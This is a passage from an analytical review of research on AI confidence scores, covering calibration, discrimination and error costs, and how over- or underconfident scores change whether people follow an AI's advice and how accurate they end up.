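The worked example assumes that the person is equally accurate on questions that are easy for the AI and questions that are hard for it. When that isn't true, even calibrated scores can fail to make the team more accurate, as Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. Their participants guessed from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants were right 65% of the time and the AI was right 75% of the time, and the researchers had checked that the AI's scores were calibrated. Seeing the scores made people switch to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, as it should, but the team's accuracy did not improve. Participants were less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence, so there was no level at which overruling it would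 have raised accuracy.

The example can reproduce this. Let the person be right on 80% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, which is still 65% overall. The AI is now better on both kinds, and following it everywhere gives 70%. But a person who compares each score with their overall accuracy of 65% will overrule the AI on the hard questions and reach only 67.5%, although the scores are perfectly calibrated. (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez have proved a more general result, that calibrated scores can mislead even a rational user.)

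People can also lose accuracy by counting the same evidence twice. This happens when a person and the AI rely on the same clue, but the person treats the AI's opinion as new information. Kong and colleagues show that a weak AI can then leave the person less accurate than they were alone. The workers in their experiment gave the AI so little weight that this would happen only if a worker already had more than 86% of the AI's evidence, even if the worker made no allowance for the overlap. The estimated overlap was about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so double counting was probably not a serious problem in that experiment.

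### Unequal costs

Accuracy treats all errors alike, but some are worse than others. Suppose following wrong advice costs twice as much as rejecting correct advice, as it might for a doctor whose hospital is harder on those who abandon a correct diagnosis than on those who stick to a wrong one. The doctor should follow the AI only if it is more than twice as likely to be right as they are:

$$\frac{a(1-h)}{h(1-a)}>2$$

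For h = 65%, this raises the threshold from 65% to about 79%. (Here the independence of errors does matter, because the rule depends on how much more likely the AI is to be right.) Applied to the worked example, with one wrong rejection as the unit of cost, the change has these effects:

| | Equal costs | Wrong acceptance costs double |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for following the AI | 65% | 79% |
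| Exaggeration needed to cause harm | over 10 points | about 24 points |
| Understatement needed to cause harm | over 20 points | about 6 points |
| Extra cost per 100 questions of following everything | 5 | 20 |
| Extra cost per 100 questions of following nothing | 10 | 5 |

Underconfidence used to do more harm than overconfidence. Now overconfidence does four times as much harm as underconfidence once it changes the person's behaviour, but it has to be much larger to have that effect. A score 15 points too high used to lower accuracy by 5 points, but it no longer changes any decision by a person who applies the new threshold.

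How much harm a mistake does often depends on what the AI recommends. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) models an expert for whom missing a disease is three times as bad as a false alarm. This expert accepts advice that the disease is present more readily than advice that it is absent, so the same confidence score can be enough to persuade them in the first case but not in the second.

When doctors use a predicted risk to decide whether to treat a patient, the threshold can be far from 50%. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) give an example from colorectal cancer in which the benefit of treating someone who has the disease is 89 times the harm of treating someone who doesn't, so it is worth treating anyone whose true risk is above about 1.1%. If the scores may be off by a known amount in an unknown direction, they recommend moving the threshold to make the more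 harmful mistake less likely. With a threshold of 5%, for instance, it can be sensible to treat a patient whose predicted risk is 4%, because an underestimate would do much more harm than an overestimate.

Effort is a cost as well. Bansal and colleagues consider a person who has not yet answered and can either accept the AI's answer or work the question out. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses β and the work costs λ, the person should accept at any score of at least

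$$h-\frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}$$

With h = 65%, β = 1 and λ = 0.1, the threshold drops to 60%, and the person will accept the AI's answers to hard questions if it overstates its confidence by 5 points. A larger penalty for mistakes raises the threshold again, to 64% if β is 9.

### When a less accurate AI is the better partner

Suppose the AI in the worked example is replaced with one that is right on 72% of both easy and hard questions and always shows 72%. Both AIs are calibrated, and the new one is more accurate overall, at 72% compared with 70%. But the person follows it on every question and so is right on 72% of them, three points lower than before. The old AI had better discrimination (its scores separated right answers from wrong ones), so the person knew when to overrule it.

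Li and Steyvers worked out when this happens. They assume that the AI's scores, expressed as log-odds, follow one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong ones, with equal spread. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d. The person knows how accurate the AI is at each score and follows it from the point at which it becomes more accurate than they are. If θ is the AI's overall accuracy, the team's accuracy is

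$$h\,[\theta\,\Phi(r)+(1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)]+\theta\,[1-\Phi(r)], \qquad r=\frac{\operatorname{logit}(h)-\operatorname{logit}(\theta)}{d}-\frac{d}{2}$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and logit(p) is the log-odds of p. The first part covers the questions on which the person keeps their own answer, and the second covers the correct AI answers they accept. The formula depends on the distance between the two curves but not on their position, so shifting all the scores by the same amount in log-odds would not affect this ideal user. Discrimination matters unless one choice is always best. For example, a person who is guessing should always follow the AI, so the more accurate AI is the better partner for them.

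In a test of the idea, 110 people watched coloured dots for three seconds and picked the most common of four colours. Each person worked with one of five AIs for 100 trials. In the table, AUC measures the AI's discrimination, and the last column shows the formula's result for each group's initial accuracy.

| AI accuracy | AUC | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
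| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

People who used the 55% AI did significantly better than those who used any of the three AIs that were more accurate but had lower discrimination. They came close to the ideal user, but unlike most users, they saw the correct answer after every trial and could learn what the AI's scores meant. Their AI also had an exceptional AUC of 0.99. Raising the AUC from 0.50 to 0.76, about the level of GPT-3.5, increased final accuracy by only two points.

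Developers may find it hard to make this trade deliberately. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to maximize the team's expected payoff, which usually reduced accuracy somewhat. In simulations with a linear classifier, the payoff from actual decisions rose from 0.593 to 0.654 on one artificial dataset. The payoff fell on all four real datasets, which covered lending, credit risk, reoffending and hospital deaths.

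## What do people do when the scores are too high or too low throughout?

People switch to an AI's answers more often when all its scores are too high, and less often when they are all too low. In the city experiment, shifting the scores by 10 points in either direction cut the benefit of the AI's advice by about two fifths.

Li and colleagues recruited 126 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned 42 to each version of the AI. Without help, people identify about 65% of these photographs correctly. All three AIs were right on 70%, but their mean confidence scores were 60%, 70% and 80%. Each person sorted 10 photographs for practice and then 30 more, and never learned which answers were right. The groups were similar in how well they knew the three cities, how confident they were in general and what they thought of AI. The averages below are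 for the 30 main tasks and come from the 2024 version of the paper, which the researchers have since revised and retitled.

| Measure | Percentage of | Underconfident AI | Calibrated AI | Overconfident AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption (switching to the AI's answer) | tasks on which the person first disagreed with the AI | 40.5% | 57.0% | 69.6% |
| Over-reliance ("misuse") | the person's switches to the AI's answer | 29.6% | 28.2% | 41.3% |
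| Under-reliance ("disuse") | the 21 tasks on which the AI was right | 83.3% | 73.0% | 73.2% |
| Accuracy gain | all 30 tasks | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |

The differences in accuracy gain are unlikely to be due to chance. Users of the overconfident AI gained 4.7 points less than users of the calibrated AI (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 7.9), and users of the underconfident AI gained 5.4 points less (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 8.7). The results do not establish whether the two miscalibrated groups differed from each other. The gaps were similar in size in a second experiment, in which the researchers told people about the miscalibration.

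Every group was still more accurate after the advice than before it. Adding each group's gain to the usual starting accuracy of 65% gives a final accuracy of about 77% for the calibrated group and 72% for each of the other two. Someone who copied the AI every time would have scored 70%. The calibrated group clearly beat that, but the other two groups were too close to 70% to tell whether they did.

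No group saw the AI's answers without scores, so the experiment shows that miscalibrated scores are worse than calibrated ones, but not whether they are worse than no scores at all.

### What the percentages count

The paper defines the first three rates only as percentages of "tasks", so the denominators in the table are inferred from its results. The disuse rate appears to be a percentage of the 21 tasks on which the AI was right. For 42 people, those tasks give 882 cases, and the three group averages correspond to almost exactly 735, 644 and 646 of them.

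The 83% disuse rate includes the many tasks on which a person had already chosen the right city and had no reason to switch, so it doesn't mean that people rejected nearly all the advice that could have helped them. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, each person started out wrong on about 7 of the 21 tasks. On those 7, users of the underconfident AI rejected the correct advice about 52% of the time, compared with 23% for users of the calibrated AI. That is a difference of about 29 points, compared with 10 in the table.

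The misuse rate is the share of a person's switches that went to a wrong answer, so it does not measure how much of the AI's wrong advice the person followed. Someone who switches twice, once to a wrong answer, has a misuse rate of 50% even if they rejected the AI's other eight wrong answers.

### Where the accuracy went

The averages are precise enough to estimate how many good and bad switches each group made. The disuse rate gives the number of wrong answers that people corrected. Subtracting the net gain in right answers from that number gives the number of right answers that people gave up, provided nobody changed to an answer that neither they nor the AI had given.

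| Total for 42 people (1,260 decisions) | Underconfident AI | Calibrated AI | Overconfident AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected by switching to the AI | 147 | 238 | 236 |
| Right answers abandoned for the AI's wrong one | 65 | 88 | 145 |
| Net gain in right answers | 82 | 150 | 91 |

The overconfident AI's users switched more often than the calibrated AI's users, but they made no more corrections and abandoned more right answers, 145 compared with 88. This is probably because few corrections were left to make. Under the same assumption of independent errors, the calibrated group made about 238 of some 308 possible corrections. In most of the remaining disagreements, the AI was wrong and the person was right. People tend to accept advice first when they are least sure of their own answer, so higher scores will mostly add switches when people are surer and more often right. Chance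 may exaggerate the pattern, because with groups this size the true difference in corrections could be about 40 in either direction.

With the underconfident AI, people made 91 fewer corrections than with the calibrated one, but also abandoned 23 fewer right answers. The low scores protected people from some bad advice, but this benefit was much smaller than the loss from missed corrections. People followed the underconfident AI on about 17% of its wrong answers, compared with 23% in the calibrated group and 38% in the overconfident one. The misuse rate doesn't show this protection because it divides bad switches by all switches, and both numbers were smaller with the underconfident AI.

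If all errors are equally bad, underconfident and overconfident scores did about the same harm. People shown underconfident scores gave 68 fewer right answers than the calibrated group, and people shown overconfident scores gave 59 fewer. If abandoning a right answer is twice as bad as missing a correction, overconfidence does more harm. With a missed correction counted as one unit, the loss would be 116 units from overconfidence and 45 from underconfidence, assuming people still made the same decisions.

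### Why the mediation analysis adds little

Li and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the paths that might produce it. For the overconfident AI, they attribute −6.2 points of accuracy gain to misuse and +2.9 points to adoption. The remaining −1.3 points are not statistically significant. For the underconfident AI, they attribute −9.1 points to disuse and +3.2 points to adoption, with a remainder of 0.5. They conclude that people's reliance "fully mediated" the effect of the scores.

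It could hardly have been otherwise. Let C be the number of corrections a person makes and L the number of right answers they abandon. Leaving aside the few switches from one wrong city to another,

$$\text{gain}=\frac{C-L}{30}, \qquad \text{disuse}=1-\frac{C}{21}, \qquad \text{misuse}=\frac{L}{C+L}$$

The gain is calculated from the same switches as the other rates, so over-reliance and under-reliance explain the loss of accuracy by definition.

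Overconfident scores increased adoption and underconfident scores reduced it, yet the analysis gives both changes a positive effect on accuracy. More switching would therefore have to help in the first comparison and hurt in the second. The first comparison holds the share of bad switches constant, so more switching also means more corrections. The second holds the number of corrections constant, so any additional switch must be a mistake. The signs of these effects follow from the definitions and aren't evidence of how people think.

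The random assignment supports a simpler conclusion. Changing the scores changed what people did, and their final accuracy suffered.

### Did higher scores go with right answers?

Individual scores ranged from about 45% to 75% for the underconfident AI, 55% to 85% for the calibrated one and 65% to 95% for the overconfident one. The paper does not report the AI's discrimination, meaning whether right answers received higher scores than wrong ones within a group.

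If they did not, the "calibrated" AI was calibrated only on average. If its scores were also spread evenly over the range and the bins were narrow, its ECE would be 0.075, compared with about 0.108 for the other two versions under the same conditions. The three versions would differ much less in ECE than in their mean scores.

The comparison between groups is fair as long as the scores varied around the mean in the same way in each group. But the uncertainty makes it harder to tell how far the results apply to other systems. Users of the calibrated AI accepted roughly 77% of the answers that could correct their mistakes and about 36% of the wrong answers that could mislead them. If the scores carried no information about individual answers, these users relied entirely on their own knowledge of the cities to tell good advice from bad. With a real AI whose scores separate right answers from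 wrong ones fairly well, the scores would have helped them too, and shifting every score by the same amount might have done more or less harm.

### Why people did not follow the scores all the way

Under the threshold rule, someone who was right 65% of the time would have switched in almost every disagreement with the overconfident AI, but people actually switched in 70% of them. With the underconfident AI, the same rule would have that person switch in about a third of disagreements if the scores were evenly spread, and people switched in 40%. Between the lowest and highest scores, adoption rose by about 1.5 percentage points for each point of score, which fits trust that increases gradually much better than a sharp threshold.

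One reason may be that people overrate themselves. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people responded too little to an AI's predictions, more because they were overconfident in their own judgement than because they had too little confidence in the AI. A person who is right 65% of the time but feels 80% sure will stick with their own answer over an AI answer scored at 75%, even if they trust the score. This would make overconfident scores less harmful and underconfident ones more harmful.

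In a randomized experiment, *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's. An overconfident AI could therefore make people more confident in both their own answers and the AI's, and an underconfident AI could make them doubt both. If people compare their own confidence with the AI's, some of the shift in the scores would cancel out. The city experiment did not measure people's confidence in each answer, so we can't tell how much this mattered there.

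In a survey after the practice tasks, all three groups reported similar trust in the AI's scores, predictions and overall ability, and most users of the miscalibrated AIs thought the scores were about right. Distrust of the scores therefore does not explain the differences between the groups, since users found the different scores equally believable and acted on them.

High scores could do further harm in ordinary use by discouraging people from thinking for themselves. Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The city experiment largely excluded this effect, because everyone had to choose a city before seeing the AI's answer and score. Many products show the AI's answer immediately, so someone who sees "95%" first may never form an opinion that could contradict it.

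### When people have more to go on than a score

Li and Steyvers also shifted the scores of whole systems. They divided 200 people among AIs with standard, overconfident, underconfident and reversed scores. The reversed scores were higher for answers that were more likely to be wrong. Participants predicted whether the AI was right rather than choosing between its answer and their own, so the experiment tests whether people can interpret shifted scores. It doesn't measure how often people adopt the AI's answers or how much their accuracy improves, so it can't be compared with the city experiment on those measures.

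In more natural conditions, the score may matter much less. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players in two tournaments. For each question, a team of players first agreed on an answer. The team then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, before giving its final answer. Entrants to an open competition built the 16 AIs using older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

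The advice raised the teams' accuracy from 42.8% on their first answers to 81.7% on their final answers, while picking one of the AIs at random would have given 59.4%. But confidence was not a strong predictor of whether a team switched. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons players gave. Agreement with or between the AIs guided 54.8% of decisions, the players' own knowledge 35.0%, the explanations 4.4% and the confidence scores only 2.2%. Decisions based on the players' own knowledge were right 92.4% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those based on confidence. The 52.3% figure is very imprecise, because 2.2% of all 1,440 decisions would be only about 32.

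The players had good reason to look beyond the scores, because different people had built the AIs and 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. When a question asked for the element halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence and the other answered nitrogen, the right answer, with 87%. The team kept its own answer, nitrogen. On another question, one AI supported a team's answer with 95% confidence, but the team switched to the other AI's answer, shown at 80%, because that AI's explanation quoted the question. The new answer was right.

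Shifting the scores might still have had an effect. Gor and colleagues observed the scores the AIs produced and did not vary them at random. A high score may often accompany an easy question, which the team has already answered correctly and has no reason to reconsider, and that would hide some of the score's influence. Players may also respond to a score without mentioning it. In the city experiment, by contrast, people saw only the AI's answer and its score, so the score had as much influence as it was ever likely to have. A 10-point shift will probably sway users less when they can also read an explanation or consult a second AI.

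Knowledge of the subject may also protect people from wrong AI answers. The trivia teams abandoned only 1.7% of their initially right answers for an AI's wrong answer. In the city experiment, the rate was about 8% with the underconfident AI, 11% with the calibrated one and 18% with the overconfident one, assuming each group started at 65% accuracy. But the trivia players also worked in teams, saw two AIs and practised with them over several rounds, so we can't attribute the gap to expertise alone.

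These percentages may not hold for doctors. Li and colleagues suggest that people may be more conservative in medicine and other high-risk work because losses there weigh more heavily on them. A doctor who needs a higher score before giving up a diagnosis would be misled less often by scores that are too high, but more often by scores that are too low. However, professionals do not all err towards caution. Gor and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges disregarded helpful AI bail recommendations, and other research in which physicians changed correct diagnoses to match an AI's suggestion.

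## What happens when a wrong answer looks certain or a right one looks doubtful?

Even an AI with calibrated scores sometimes gives a wrong answer with high confidence or a right answer with low confidence. If it shows 80% confidence on ten answers and 20% on another ten, two of the first ten are wrong and two of the second ten are right. The city experiment shifted every score at once, so it can't show how a high-confidence wrong answer or a low-confidence right answer affects the person who sees it.

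In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. After choosing an answer, each person saw the answer of a supposed AI and was told that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. They could then change their own answer, and they rated the usefulness of the advice from 1 to 4. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. People in a pilot study had solved only about 26% without help.

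The AI's confidence matched its correctness on eight puzzles (high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one) and did not match on seven. The other five puzzles showed medium confidence, to make the AI more believable. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the matched puzzles (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on the mismatched ones (0 to 4).

"Appropriate reliance" was also higher on the matched puzzles, at 0.47 compared with 0.25. This is the share of decisions in which the person ended up right despite wrong advice, used right advice to correct a mistake, became more confident when both they and the AI were right, or became less confident when both were wrong. A participant who was right and already at the top of the confidence scale could not become more confident when the AI agreed, so the other 53% of decisions on matched puzzles may include some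 that people handled well.

### The two bias ratios

Fregosi and colleagues measure over-reliance and under-reliance with odds ratios from the technology dominance framework. Automation bias covers people whose first answer was right and who then saw wrong advice. Let L be the number of right answers they gave up, K the number they kept and N the number of all decisions in the group of puzzles. Using the definition that Casolin and colleagues give,

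$$\text{automation bias}=\frac{L/(N-L)}{K/(N-K)}$$

Conservatism bias covers people whose first answer was wrong and who then saw right advice. If R is the number who stayed wrong and C the number who corrected their answer,

$$\text{conservatism bias}=\frac{R/(N-R)}{C/(N-C)}$$

In both cases, a value of 1 means the good and bad responses were equally common, and a higher value means more bias.

| | Matched | Mismatched | High confidence | Medium confidence | Low confidence |
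|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 | 0.53 | 1.44 | 5.96 |

Even when a wrong answer looked certain, most people who had started out right stayed right (the automation bias was 0.46, well below 1). But when a right answer looked doubtful, most people who could have used it to correct a mistake did not (the conservatism bias was 6.29, far above 1).

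The ratios in the table show that people followed advice more when it looked certain, but they provide no separate evidence about calibration, because comparing mismatched with matched advice repeats the comparison between high and low confidence. Automation bias is 0.46 for both mismatched and high-confidence advice, with the same confidence interval, because both figures describe the same decisions. The ratio counts only wrong advice, and wrong advice is mismatched exactly when its confidence is high. For the same reason, matched and low-confidence advice share the value of 0.14. For conservatism, mismatched advice pairs with low-confidence advice and matched advice with high-confidence advice, because right advice is mismatched when its confidence is low. The paired conservatism ratios differ slightly (such as 6.29 and 5.96) only because N is the number of decisions on seven puzzles in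 one case and on eight in the other.

### What people did with each kind of advice

The paper does not state how many puzzles had each combination of answer and label, but the counts can be reconstructed from its averages. The usefulness ratings fit only if seven puzzles had a high label and eight had a low one. Given that split, the two conservatism ratios for right AI answers with a low label imply that about 447 people kept a wrong answer and 100 corrected theirs. Together these make 547 wrong first answers, or 74% of the decisions on four puzzles, which is the share expected from the pilot. The other numbers follow from these. The changes in accuracy below are rougher than the percentages because they leave out the few people who changed their answer against the AI's advice.

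| AI's answer | Confidence | Puzzles | Who changed their answer | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | 4 | 62% of those who were wrong | about +45 points |
| Right | Low | 4 | 18% of those who were wrong | about +14 points |
| Wrong | Low | 4 | 13% of those who were right | about −3 points |
| Wrong | High | 3 | 33% of those who were right | about −13 points |

The 2-point gain on mismatched puzzles is therefore an average of two different results. Right answers shown with low confidence still helped people, though much less than right answers shown with high confidence. Wrong answers shown with high confidence made people less accurate than they had been working alone.

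Low confidence in a right answer lowered accuracy by about 31 points, and high confidence in a wrong one lowered it by about 10. The first drop was larger mainly because most participants started out wrong, so they had many mistakes the AI could correct and few right answers it could talk them out of.

### Calibration or discrimination?

Calibration describes groups of answers, and the AI at the start of this section was perfectly calibrated even though it gave four mismatched answers. Fregosi and colleagues apply the term to single answers, calling matched ones "calibrated" and mismatched ones "miscalibrated". An AI's discrimination would be perfect if all its answers were matched and reversed if they were all mismatched.

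The experiment therefore varies discrimination at least as much as calibration. The paper equates miscalibrated scores with poor metacognitive sensitivity, which is another name for poor discrimination. By the reconstruction above, the scripted AI was right on 4 of 7 puzzles with high confidence, 2 of 5 with medium and 4 of 8 with low. Its AUC was about 0.53, barely better than chance, so correcting its scores, for example by relabelling "highly confident" as "57%", would not produce the 20-point gain.

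Li and Steyvers found in *Learning to Trust* that reversed discrimination is also harder for users than a plain shift in the scores. In the first ten trials, people who saw reversed scores judged the AI correctly 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing, compared with 55% for people with the overconfident AI and 62% for those with the underconfident one. People with the reversed AI improved to 69% by the last ten trials, but they learned the right answer after every judgement.

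### The puzzles themselves

Every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order, and each puzzle always came with the same advice and label. The 62% who accepted confident right answers and the 18% who accepted hesitant right answers were therefore responding to different puzzles. If the hesitant answers happened to come with puzzles whose solutions are hard to check, people would have accepted them less often under any label. Adding participants would not fix this, because there would still be only three or four puzzles of each kind.

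The researchers chose puzzles of comparable difficulty, but the results suggest that some differences remained. Confident wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 13 points, and a third of the people who were right at first gave up their answer. So nearly 40% of first answers to those puzzles must have been right, compared with 26% on the puzzles with hesitant right answers. The medium-confidence results also suggest that difficulty varied. People gave up right answers less often when a wrong answer was labeled medium confidence than when it was labeled low confidence (0.07 compared with 0.14), and it is hard to see why the label would cause that. Chance could also explain this difference, because the two confidence intervals overlap.

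The order of the puzzles may matter too. The researchers kept wrong and mismatched advice out of the first three puzzles so that people would not lose trust in the AI right away. So at least one of the four confident right answers, and possibly three, came before the AI's first mistake.

A better design would show the same right answer with high confidence to half the participants and with low confidence to the others. Fregosi and colleagues recommend randomizing the order and assigning confidence by probability in future studies. The puzzles alone are unlikely to explain a difference as large as 62% versus 18%, especially since people also followed the higher scores in the city experiment, but the exact size of the difference is not very reliable.

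### Did people sense the mismatch?

Participants rated the matched advice as slightly more useful than the mismatched advice (2.21 vs. 2.09 on the four-point scale, p = 0.002), although nobody had told them that some labels were misleading. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people could "at some level" detect whether the AI's confidence fitted its answers. They think this may also explain the high conservatism bias, because people may have rejected right answers shown with low confidence when they noticed that something was wrong.

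The explanation fails for conservatism bias. To notice that the system should be more confident in a right answer, a person must suspect that the answer is right, in which case they should accept it. But the participants mostly rejected the right answers. They had just read that the system was only "slightly confident", which is enough to explain the rejections.

The confidence label explains part of the gap in usefulness ratings between matched and mismatched puzzles. People rated high-confidence advice at 2.48 and low-confidence advice at 1.87. Half of the matched puzzles had a high-confidence label, compared with three of the seven mismatched ones. If usefulness depended on the label alone, the averages would be about 2.18 for matched puzzles and 2.13 for mismatched ones, which accounts for roughly a third of the gap.

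The rest could arise if people found confident advice more useful when it was right. For example, all four published averages would result if people rated low-confidence advice at 1.87 whether it was right or wrong, confident right answers at 2.55 and confident errors at 2.38. Other values would fit as well, because the paper doesn't report the ratings separately for right and wrong advice, but these are plausible. A person who tries a confidently offered solution to a logic puzzle can often see whether it works, so they could judge the answer without sensing anything about the AI's calibration. A review of medical studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, also found that participants rated correct advice as more useful than incorrect advice.

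People seem to pick up some signs of correctness, but the AI's confidence affects them more. In a fact-checking experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measured how confident people were in their own decisions after seeing an AI's advice. They were more confident when the AI was right and when its certainty was high, but certainty had the larger effect (partial η² of 0.12, compared with 0.03 for correctness).

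### The effect on later answers

A misleading score can also change how people treat later answers. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people judge whether an AI's answers to 60 questions were right and bet up to 10 cents on each judgement. The questions had invented premises, such as a painting discovered in a hidden vault, so participants could judge the answers only by the score. After each bet, they learned whether the AI had been right and won or lost their stake.

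A control group of 39 people saw ordinary answers throughout. Two other groups saw ten ordinary answers, then five misleading ones, then 45 more ordinary ones. The misleading answers were wrong answers with confidence scores of 70% to 100% for one group (30 people), and right answers with scores of 10% to 40% for the other (40 people).

| Group | Average earnings per question afterwards |
|---|---|
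| No misleading answers | 5.2 cents |
| Five hesitant right answers | 4.2 cents |
| Five confident errors | 4.0 cents |

So five misleading answers cut later earnings by about a fifth, even though the AI had gone back to normal. These figures don't include what people lost on the five answers themselves. Only 20% of participants judged the first confident error correctly, and the average bet on it was 8 cents.

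The lasting loss came partly from caution. After question 40, people who had seen five confident errors judged the AI correctly 90% of the time, nearly as often as the control group (92%), but they bet only 5.3 cents on average, compared with the control group's 6.8. When all the confident errors were in mathematics, people also lowered their bets on trivia, and vice versa, though by less than in the subject with the errors.

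Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that confident errors harm the team more than hesitant right answers do. Their evidence on trust is good, since bets fell much further after confident errors, but their evidence on earnings is weak. The difference between 4.0 and 4.2 cents is small for groups of 30 and 40 people, and they report no test of it. In other groups, people who saw one confident error later earned 4.8 cents per question, while those who saw three earned 5.0. More errors are unlikely to have helped, so a gap of 0.2 cents is probably within chance variation. The larger trend is more convincing, since earnings were only 3.7 cents after seven errors and 2.9 after nine.

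This experiment also changes discrimination more than calibration. The AI's ordinary answers, which the researchers call calibrated, had scores of 45% to 85% when right and 20% to 55% when wrong. All answers above 55% were therefore right and all those below 45% were wrong, which implies an AUC of about 0.96 but an ECE of about 0.27. Adding five misleading answers hardly changed the ECE. The researchers report 0.29 for the control group, 0.28 when five wrong answers had high scores and 0.30 when five right answers had low scores. (They print these values with a percent sign, apparently by mistake.) A developer who monitored only ECE would have missed the change that reduced users' earnings by a fifth.

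### Which error does more harm?

The answer depends largely on how often the person is right without help. In the puzzle experiment, low confidence reduced the acceptance of useful corrections by 44 percentage points, from 62% to 18%. High confidence increased the loss of right answers by 20 points, from 13% to 33%. If h is the share of first answers that are right, the average loss of accuracy per answer is

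$$\text{hesitant right answer: } 44(1-h) \qquad\qquad \text{confident error: } 20h$$

The two do equal harm when h is about 69%. For someone who is right less often, as the puzzle solvers were, a hesitant right answer does more harm. Someone who is right 90% of the time loses 18 points from a confident error and about 4 from a hesitant right answer. If giving up a right answer is twice as bad as missing a correction, the harms are equal when h is about 52%. These rates come from one set of puzzles, and experts may be harder to sway in either direction, so the percentage could be different for them.

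How often each error occurs also matters. An AI that is right on 90% of questions gives nine right answers that could look doubtful for every wrong answer that could look certain. The doubtful-looking right answers can therefore do more harm in total, even when each one does less harm than a wrong answer that looks certain.

The effect on trust depends on whether users find out if the answer was right. In the betting game they found out within seconds, and a confident error made them more cautious afterward. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may never learn that an answer given with 95% confidence was wrong, and would then have no reason to doubt the next one.

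## Can users tell that the scores are wrong?

Most people can't, at least when they never learn which of the AI's answers were right. In the city experiment, 11 of the 42 people who used the overconfident AI (26%) recognized that it was overconfident, and 12 of the 42 who used the underconfident one (29%) recognized that it was underconfident.

In the survey after the practice round, Li and colleagues asked people to choose between unconfident, well-calibrated and overconfident, so a random pick would have been right 33% of the time. The lower rates are probably because most people assumed the scores were right, having no reason to think otherwise, rather than because their sense of the AI's accuracy was worse than random. The survey also explained overconfidence and underconfidence, with examples, just before asking the question. This may have made some people suspicious, and users of ordinary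 products don't get such a hint.

Trust in the scores was also similar across the groups, averaging 4.9 out of 7 for both the underconfident and overconfident AIs and 5.1 for the calibrated one (p = 0.50). Because the groups were small, the true difference in trust between the calibrated AI and either of the others could still be about half a point.

### How many answers would it take?

The task would have been hard even if the researchers had revealed the right city after every photograph. Suppose an AI shows 80% on average and is right 70% of the time. A user who wants to establish that the scores are too high has to check about

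$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.7\times 0.3}{0.1^2}\approx 165$$

answers. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of suspecting a calibrated AI, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of catching a miscalibrated one. (This version takes the random variation from the AI's true accuracy. The usual test also uses the displayed score, and needs about 137 answers for the overconfident AI and 181 for the underconfident one.)

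After ten answers, the standard error of the observed accuracy is 14 points, which is larger than the 10-point gap the user is trying to detect. The AI in the city experiment got seven of the ten practice photographs right. A calibrated AI with scores of 80% would get seven or fewer right about 32% of the time, so even a user who remembered every practice result would have had only weak evidence of overconfidence.

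Larger gaps between confidence and accuracy are much easier to detect, because the number of checked answers needed falls with the square of the gap. At the same accuracy, detecting a 20-point gap takes about 41 answers, while a 5-point gap takes about 660. Some leading models' scores are roughly 50 points too high on Humanity's Last Exam, and fewer than ten checked answers would usually be enough to detect a gap that large.

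### Judging the AI by agreement

Without the right answers, a user can only compare the AI's answers with their own. Let h be the person's accuracy and a the AI's. If their errors are independent and the two wrong cities are equally tempting, they agree on a share

$$ha+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-h)(1-a)$$

of the photographs. With h = 65% and a = 70%, that is 51%. The AI gave equally accurate answers in all three versions, so the expected agreement was also the same. A person who mistook agreement for accuracy would have concluded that all three AIs were overconfident, including the underconfident one with its average score of 60%.

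Even if this person knew exactly how accurate they were and allowed for their own mistakes, they would need about 870 photographs to tell the 70% AI from one that was right 80% of the time. They would agree with the 80% AI on 55.5% of the photographs, less than 5 points more than with the 70% AI.

Agreement is more informative on questions where the person feels sure. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people use such agreement as a substitute for feedback. An adviser who disagrees with you is probably wrong if you are certain of your answer, but you learn little from disagreement on a question you guessed. Suppose a person in the city task is right on 90% of the photographs they feel sure about. About 250 of those photographs would be enough to distinguish an AI that is 70% accurate from one that is 80% accurate.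 But these photographs may be easy for the AI too, and then its record on them will be better than its record overall.

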